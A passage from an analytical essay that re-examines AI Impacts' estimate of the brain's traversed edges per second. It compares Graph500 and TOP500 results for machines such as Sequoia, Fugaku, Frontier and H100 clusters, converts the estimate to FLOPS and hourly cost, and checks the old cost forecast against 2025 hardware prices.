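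Graph500 lists 680,960 cores for Spain's MareNostrum 5 ACC, while the copy of the TOP500 on parallel.ru lists 663,040. The whole difference arises because Graph500's figure uses 40 cores for each of the machine's 2,240 Xeon processors (two in each of 1,120 nodes), while the TOP500's uses 32.

Frontier's core counts in the two lists agree, but its search may not have used all of those cores. The lists count 944 cores per node, of which 64 are in the central processor and the rest are parts of GPUs. Graph500 describes Frontier's search program as a "Fugaku Derivative", and Fugaku's program was written for central processors. If Frontier's version left the GPUs idle, as Tianhe-2's search apparently did with its Phis, the run used about 592,000 cores and the ratio is 0.34. The Graph500 list doesn't show whether the search used the GPUs, and Frontier's ratio differs by a factor of 15 between the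 two cases.

### How much is software?

These ratios partly reflect that computers have improved more at arithmetic than at moving data. On HPCG, a sparse benchmark that depends heavily on memory, Fugaku reached 3.6% of its Linpack score and Frontier 1.0%. By this measure, Fugaku has about 3.5 times as much memory performance relative to its arithmetic performance. But its GTEPS/TFLOPS ratio is 21 times Frontier's, so hardware balance probably explains only part of the gap. This comparison is rough because HPCG doesn't test the same kind of network traffic.

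Repeated runs on the same hardware are better evidence. NVIDIA's H100 GPU appears in several large runs:

| Machine | H100s | GTEPS | GTEPS per node | Approximate GTEPS/TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 ACC, 1,120 nodes | 4,480 | 15,737 | 14 | 0.09 |
| NVIDIA's Eos, 416 nodes | 3,328 | 39,085 | 94 | 0.3 |
| CoreWeave, June 2025, 512 nodes | 4,096 | 126,815 | 248 | 0.8 |
| CoreWeave, November 2025, about 1,024 nodes | 8,192 | 410,000 | 400 | 1.3 |

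NVIDIA set the current record, shown in the last row, on a cluster in a Dallas data centre owned by CoreWeave, a cloud company, using a graph of 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion edges. The node count assumes eight GPUs per node, as in Eos. The CoreWeave clusters have no TOP500 score that matches these runs, so the last column uses MareNostrum's Linpack speed of 39 TFLOPS per H100 for every row. Actual Linpack scores would differ somewhat, but not by nearly enough to explain a fourteenfold range.

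GTEPS per node was more than four times higher in the record June 2025 run on CoreWeave's cluster than on Eos. The CoreWeave run used a graph eight times larger and a cluster more than twice as large, which would normally lower the score per node. Both machines use the same GPU and the same general type of network, so most of the improvement probably came from software. Eos ran cuGraph, a general-purpose graph library, while the CoreWeave run used custom code. MareNostrum's low score is harder to interpret because its nodes have half as many GPUs and slower network links.

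The record's ratio of about 1.3 is close to what AI Impacts found in 2014. A modern GPU cluster can therefore have nearly the same ratio as Sequoia, and Frontier's 0.023 is far below what such hardware can achieve.

The Wuhan Supercomputer in China has an even higher ratio. It scored 115,358 GTEPS on 252 nodes, and its core count is consistent with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs per node, the generation before the H100. At 114 GTEPS per GPU, it was more than twice as fast per GPU as the record run. Even at the A100's theoretical peak of 19.5 TFLOPS, the ratio would be about 6 GTEPS per TFLOPS. YITU, its graph-processing system, took four and a half hours to construct the graph, compared with 43 seconds for the 512-node H100 run. Construction time doesn't count towards the score, so a program can spend hours arranging the data to make the searches fast.

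Blue Gene/Q went through the same kind of improvement before AI Impacts made its comparison:

| List | Machine | Nodes | GTEPS | GTEPS/TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Prototype | 4,096 | 253 | 0.35 |
| June 2012 | Mira | 32,768 | just over 3,500 | 0.6 |
| November 2012 | Mira | 32,768 | 10,461 | 1.83 |
| November 2014 | Mira | 49,152 | 14,982 | 1.74 |
| November 2012 | Sequoia | 65,536 | 15,363 | 1.34 |
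| November 2014 | Sequoia | 98,304 | 23,751 | 1.38 |

The 2011 score is from Graph500. *New Argonne Supercomputer Ties for First Place on the Graph 500 Benchmark*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, gives the June 2012 scores for Mira and Sequoia, and BigDATAwire's *World's Top Data-Intensive Systems Unveiled* (2012) gives the number of nodes. By November, Graph500 listed Mira at three times its June score on the same number of nodes. Both machines' later gains came almost entirely from using more nodes. AI Impacts' suspicion about better software therefore fits what happened in 2012, but not in the next two years.

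If AI Impacts had made its comparison in June 2012, Mira's ratio would have been 0.6. A later comparison could have given a ratio higher than 1.9. Cetus, a Blue Gene/Q at Argonne, is on the 2025 list with 1,384 GTEPS on 2,048 nodes, while the 2014 list has 769 GTEPS for machines of that size. Cetus' graph was half as large, but smaller graphs didn't raise the other Blue Gene/Qs' scores this much. Its ratio is 3.9, eleven times the prototype's in 2011.

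The ratios of the two non-IBM machines that AI Impacts could compare also depended on when someone last tuned the program. The K computer's ratio was 0.71 in November 2012 and 1.98 two years later. By mid-2015 it had passed Sequoia's score, which required a ratio of at least 2.3 even if K used all its cores. *Latest Graph500 Ranking of Fastest Supercomputers Released by Leading Universities at SC15* (2015) reports that K still held first place that November. Tianhe-2's entry, by contrast, was the same in 2025 as in 2014. Like K, Fugaku improved, from 138,867 GTEPS on a 2023 Graph500 list to 204,068 by June 2025, with the same nodes and a graph twice as large.

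### How the records grew

The best Graph500 score rose from 7 GTEPS in 2010 to 15,363 GTEPS in November 2012, according to *World's Most Powerful Big Data Machines Charted on Graph 500* (2012), partly because large machines were running the benchmark for the first time.

Between November 2014 and November 2025, the best Graph500 score rose 17-fold, from 23,751 to 410,000 GTEPS, while the best Linpack score rose 53-fold, from 33,863 to 1,809,000 TFLOPS. But different machines held the two records in 2025, the CoreWeave cluster on Graph500 and El Capitan on Linpack. At MareNostrum's Linpack speed per GPU, the cluster would reach less than a fifth of El Capitan's Linpack score. If El Capitan matched the cluster's ratio of TEPS to FLOPS, it would score about 2.3 million GTEPS, and the Graph500 record would have grown faster than the Linpack record since 2014. Nobody has shown that a machine as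 large as El Capitan can achieve such a ratio, and Sequoia's lower ratio suggests that it would be difficult.

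## Converting the brain estimate into FLOPS and dollars

The brain estimate of 18 to 640 trillion TEPS equals 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS. At 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS, this is about 9,500 to 337,000 TFLOPS, reported by AI Impacts as 0.9 to 33.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. AI Impacts cites the mean ratio of 1.7 in the main text of its page but divides by the median of 1.9 in the footnote with the arithmetic. Dividing by 1.7 would raise both ends by 12%, which is small compared with the factor of 36 between them.

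The division uses no information about the brain except its estimated TEPS. It is equivalent to finding how many copies of a supercomputer would match the brain's TEPS and adding up their FLOPS. Matching the brain would take 0.76 to 27 copies of Sequoia, which together would reach 1.3 × 10¹⁶ to 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS on Linpack.

### Operations per synaptic event

A machine with 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS has about 530 FLOPS for every TEPS. The conversion therefore assigns about 530 floating-point operations to each spike that arrives at a synapse. These are operations that the machine could have done on Linpack in the time it took to traverse one edge, not operations that the graph search performs.

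Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, estimated the computation per synaptic event directly, allowing 1 to 100 operations. One operation is enough for a very simple model of how a spike affects the receiving neuron, and the rest of the range allows for complications. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, he got 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, which would require 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

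AI Impacts' range for synaptic events lies inside Carlsmith's. At 1 to 100 operations each, its events would take 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. The converted figures are higher because they assign 5 to 530 times as many operations to each event. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the conversion's 530 operations per event also have to cover updating the neurons. Carlsmith considered those updates separately, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOPS per neuron, which comes to the same 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS for the whole brain.

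The similarity between the two calculations makes the FLOPS figure less independent of other brain estimates than the TEPS figure is. AI Impacts estimated the brain's TEPS without deciding how much computation the brain does. Converting to FLOPS requires that decision, which is made here using data from supercomputers. The result is a number of synapses times a firing rate times a number of operations, like many other estimates of brain FLOPS. If neurons fire less often than people think, all of these estimates are too high, and agreement between them wouldn't reveal the error.

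The converted range falls among the other estimates that AI Impacts lists, but published estimates run from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS, so almost any method would produce a figure within that span. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI systems with the brain functions they resemble and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a simulation of spiking neurons, 10²² for one that includes their detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their metabolism.

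### The same brain, converted with later machines

The ratios for later machines give very different results:

| Source of the ratio | GTEPS/TFLOPS | Operations per synaptic event | Brain, low (FLOPS) | Brain, high (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan Supercomputer | 5.9 | 170 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Median of eight machines, 2014 | 1.9 | 530 | 9.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Record H100 run, 2025 | 1.3 | 780 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ |
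| Fugaku | 0.48 | 2,100 | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier, if its GPUs were idle | 0.34 | 3,000 | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier, all cores | 0.023 | 44,000 | 7.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Fugaku's ratio raises the estimate about fourfold and Frontier's about eightyfold, with the brain's TEPS held constant. The highest ratio is about 250 times the lowest, so the choice of machine affects the estimate more than all the uncertainty about synapses and firing rates.

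Using any of these ratios for the brain requires assuming that the brain balances computation and communication in the same way as the chosen supercomputers. AI Impacts made its result conditional on this assumption and said it had not investigated how similar the brain's and supercomputers' ratios are likely to be.

The brain and supercomputers might have somewhat similar ratios of FLOPS to TEPS, because evolution and engineers both have limited energy and space to divide between computing and moving data. But supercomputer designers have chosen very different balances depending on what their customers run, and the brain evolved for neither Linpack nor graph search. It also isn't clear in which direction the brain would differ. If communication is its main bottleneck, it might do a lot of computing inside each neuron to make the most of every signal. On the other hand, the energy it uses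 on axons could mean that it is unusually strong in communication, in which case a supercomputer's ratio would overstate its FLOPS.

### Which FLOPS?

The converted figures are in 64-bit Linpack FLOPS, because the ratios come from the TOP500. Manufacturers usually advertise AI chips by their speed in 16-bit or less precise arithmetic, which is much faster. Data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, imply a peak of about 1,000 TFLOPS for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. MareNostrum 5 ACC reached only 39 TFLOPS per H100 on Linpack.

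Confusing an H100's 16-bit speed with its Linpack speed makes brain-equivalent hardware look very cheap. Dividing the low brain estimate of 9.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS by the 16-bit speed gives ten H100s, while dividing it by the Linpack speed gives about 240. Each H100 contributed 50 GTEPS in the record Graph500 run, so matching the brain's low TEPS estimate, without converting to FLOPS, would take 360.

Rating an H100 by its 8-bit speed wouldn't change the number of H100s needed to match the brain in this conversion. The H100's FLOPS would rise while its TEPS stayed the same, so its GTEPS/TFLOPS ratio would fall and the brain's converted FLOPS would rise by the same factor. A reader of AI Impacts' page suggested that supercomputers may already have surpassed the brain because it is closer to an 8-bit processor than to a 64-bit one. This conversion doesn't support that conclusion, though the premise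 is plausible. Carlsmith's full report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) cites evidence that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits.

### Carlsmith's communication method

Carlsmith considered four ways to estimate how many FLOPS would be enough to do everything a human brain can do. He gave most weight to modelling the brain's mechanisms, the source of his 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of a small part of the brain, and looked for upper limits in the physics of energy use. The fourth approach, which he discussed only briefly, was the "communication method". It has two premises:

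1. The brain can send certain amounts of information over certain distances each second.
2. If a brain communicates that much, some number of FLOPS is probably enough to match what it does.

Carlsmith's full report uses the TEPS estimate as one example. It multiplies AI Impacts' figure for the brain's TEPS by their supercomputer ratio, expressed as 500 to 600 FLOPS per TEPS, to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. This is AI Impacts' result with rounder numbers, so it isn't a second measurement.

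The other example comes from a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano assumed that a spike carries about 10 bits and estimated that the brain sends 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ bytes per second over long distances. NVIDIA's V100 GPU can move 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ bytes per second to other chips, which are 10 and 300 times the respective estimates for the brain. If two computers are comparable in one measured respect, the best guess without other information is that they are comparable in other respects too. The V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOPS (in 16-bit arithmetic), so on this argument the brain performs 10¹⁴ or fewer.

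That is at least 100 times lower than the TEPS result. Part of the gap probably comes from how each estimate counts spikes. A hundred billion neurons that each fire once per second and send 10 bits per spike would send about 10¹¹ bytes per second, so Christiano's short-distance figure seems to count each spike once. AI Impacts counts each spike once for every synapse it reaches, and it reaches thousands.

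Comparing the brain and a V100 on an additional measure also changes the answer a lot. A V100 has 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory takes roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together provide 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Matching the brain's power use instead gives a lower estimate, because a V100 uses 300 watts and a brain uses 20.

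Carlsmith wrote that he had not vetted either communication estimate much and didn't put much weight on them. He noted that the best balance between communication and computation varies between tasks and has changed over time in computers, and that evolution faces different constraints from human designers. The brain might also have more relevant "edges" than it has synapses. He still thought the approach might become useful with more work, such as estimating how much performance a computer gains from extra communication compared with extra arithmetic. A brain with 10²⁰ FLOPS and very little communication would then look like a poor design, since evolution could have improved it by shifting resources from computation to communication.

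Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed (less than 10%). The first figure is about a tenth of AI Impacts' low estimate, but the two estimates address different questions. Carlsmith was looking for enough computing power to do the brain's tasks, whatever the program, and doubted that "the FLOPS equivalent to the brain" has a clear meaning. He compared asking for that number to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge.

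### The price of a GTEPS-hour

AI Impacts didn't need FLOPS to put a price on brain-sized hardware. It multiplied the brain's TEPS by the price of TEPS.

AI Impacts took Sequoia's price as $250 million and assumed the machine would last five years, or $5,704 an hour. Electricity for its 7,890 kilowatts, at a cheap industrial rate of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds $395 an hour. Dividing the total by Sequoia's 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS-hour. The brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would therefore cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

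AI Impacts found prices for five of its eight machines:

| Machine | Price | $ per GTEPS-hour | Scaled by cores used | Where the price came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | $250 million | 0.26 | 0.26 | The laboratory that bought it, quoted in the press |
| K computer | $1 billion | 1.20 | 1.13 | A press report of "more than $1 billion" |
| Mira | $50 million | 0.09 | 0.09 | Unnamed reports from before the purchase |
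| Tianhe-2 | $390 million | 4.75 | 0.30 | A website's list of supercomputers |
| Blue Joule | $55 million | 0.91 | 0.46 | A news site's inference from a grant for another machine |

AI Impacts acknowledged that these sources are weak, and most don't specify whether the price covers only hardware. AI Impacts chose Sequoia because the laboratory gave the price after buying the machine. Mira looks three times cheaper, but Argonne paid for it from a $180 million grant. If Mira used the whole grant, its price was $0.29 per GTEPS-hour. The calculation also leaves out staff, buildings and software. AI Impacts found a presentation that put the full cost of a supercomputer at more than five times the hardware cost, but doubted that this ratio would apply to running AI.

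### The $100-an-hour forecast

AI Impacts then asked when brain-level TEPS would cost $100 an hour, about as much as a well-paid person. The GTEPS/TFLOPS ratio enters the cost calculation only here. Graph500 was too new to show a long-term price trend, so AI Impacts used the trend for FLOPS per dollar, which had grown tenfold roughly every four years for a quarter of a century. If the ratio stays constant, TEPS per dollar grows equally fast, and the waiting time is

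years = 4 × log₁₀(price per hour / $100)

At this rate, the cost would take 6.7 years to fall to $100 an hour from $4,700, and 12.9 years from $170,000. The page gives "seven to thirteen years" in one place and "seven to fourteen" in its summary. Counting from 2015, the low estimate should have reached $100 an hour in about 2022, and the high estimate should reach it in about 2028.

NVIDIA's record run on 8,192 H100s can be used to check the price per GTEPS-hour. *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), still ranks that cluster first in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, which is 59 cents an hour over five years. A kilowatt of power at AI Impacts' rate adds 5 cents an hour. At 50 GTEPS per GPU, the total is about $0.013 per GTEPS-hour.

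| Hardware | $ per GTEPS-hour | Brain, low ($ per hour) | Brain, high ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, as priced in 2015 | 0.26 | 4,700 | 170,000 |
| Fugaku, at $1 billion, without power | 0.11 | 2,000 | 72,000 |
| H100s, bought | 0.013 | 230 | 8,200 |
| H100s, rented at $2 an hour | 0.04 | 720 | 26,000 |

The price for bought H100s is too low because it leaves out the servers and network around the GPU cards. The rental price includes those and the owner's profit, and $2 an hour was at the cheap end of the market in 2025. For the low brain estimate to cost $100 an hour, an H100 would have to cost 28 cents an hour, less than half the hourly price of the card alone. So the low estimate is reaching $100 an hour at least three years later than the projected date of 2022. If the trend had held, it would have cost about $8 an hour by late 2025.

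The main problem was the assumed growth rate rather than the constant ratio of TEPS to FLOPS. Sequoia delivered about 69 million Linpack FLOPS per dollar of hardware, and an H100 card delivers about 1.5 billion, 22 times as many. TEPS per dollar rose 20-fold over the same period. The two grew together, as AI Impacts assumed, but each tenfold gain took more than eight years instead of four. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 delivers about 560 times as many FLOPS per dollar as Sequoia, almost exactly what a tenfold gain every four years would produce. The old trend seems to have continued in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, but that arithmetic does little to speed up graph search.

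According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's newer GB300 has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. If its TEPS per dollar improved as much, matching the low estimate would cost about $100 an hour in cards and power. Epoch AI also finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, compared with the 78% a year that AI Impacts' trend implies. At 49% a year, the cost of matching the high estimate would take roughly another nine years to fall to $100 an hour.

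The result is much more favourable for small machines. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks machines by TEPS per watt, lists a single 64-core server at Hunan University with 1,845 GTEPS at scale 26. Ten of these servers add up to more than the low brain estimate, and they would cost less than $100 an hour even at $400,000 each. About 350 would add up to the high estimate, and they would meet the $100 target if each cost less than $12,500.

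By this standard, though, hardware matching the low estimate had already met the target before AI Impacts made its forecast. About 510 copies of the Tsukuba desktop on the 2014 list, at 35 GTEPS each, would match the low estimate on paper. Together they would cost less than $100 an hour if each one's purchase price was under $8,000.

The two approaches disagree because adding up the scores of small machines ignores the network delays between them. The Hunan server searched a graph with about a billion edges in 0.6 milliseconds, while the brain has at least 180 trillion synapses. Graph 500 lists the server with about three terabytes of memory, so holding even the low estimate of the brain's edge list would take almost 1,000 servers instead of ten. That many servers would have the same network delays as a supercomputer, so the price of large machines is the better guide.

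The same machine can be much slower on a larger graph. An IBM server with a P100 GPU scored 204 GTEPS at scale 26 but 41.7 GTEPS at scale 30, where the graph is 16 times as large. AI Impacts compared its price for Sequoia with that of a small machine, the iPad 3, and got $0.26 per GTEPS-hour for both. It concluded that prices probably don't differ much between large and small machines, but the Tsukuba desktop was already far cheaper per TEPS.
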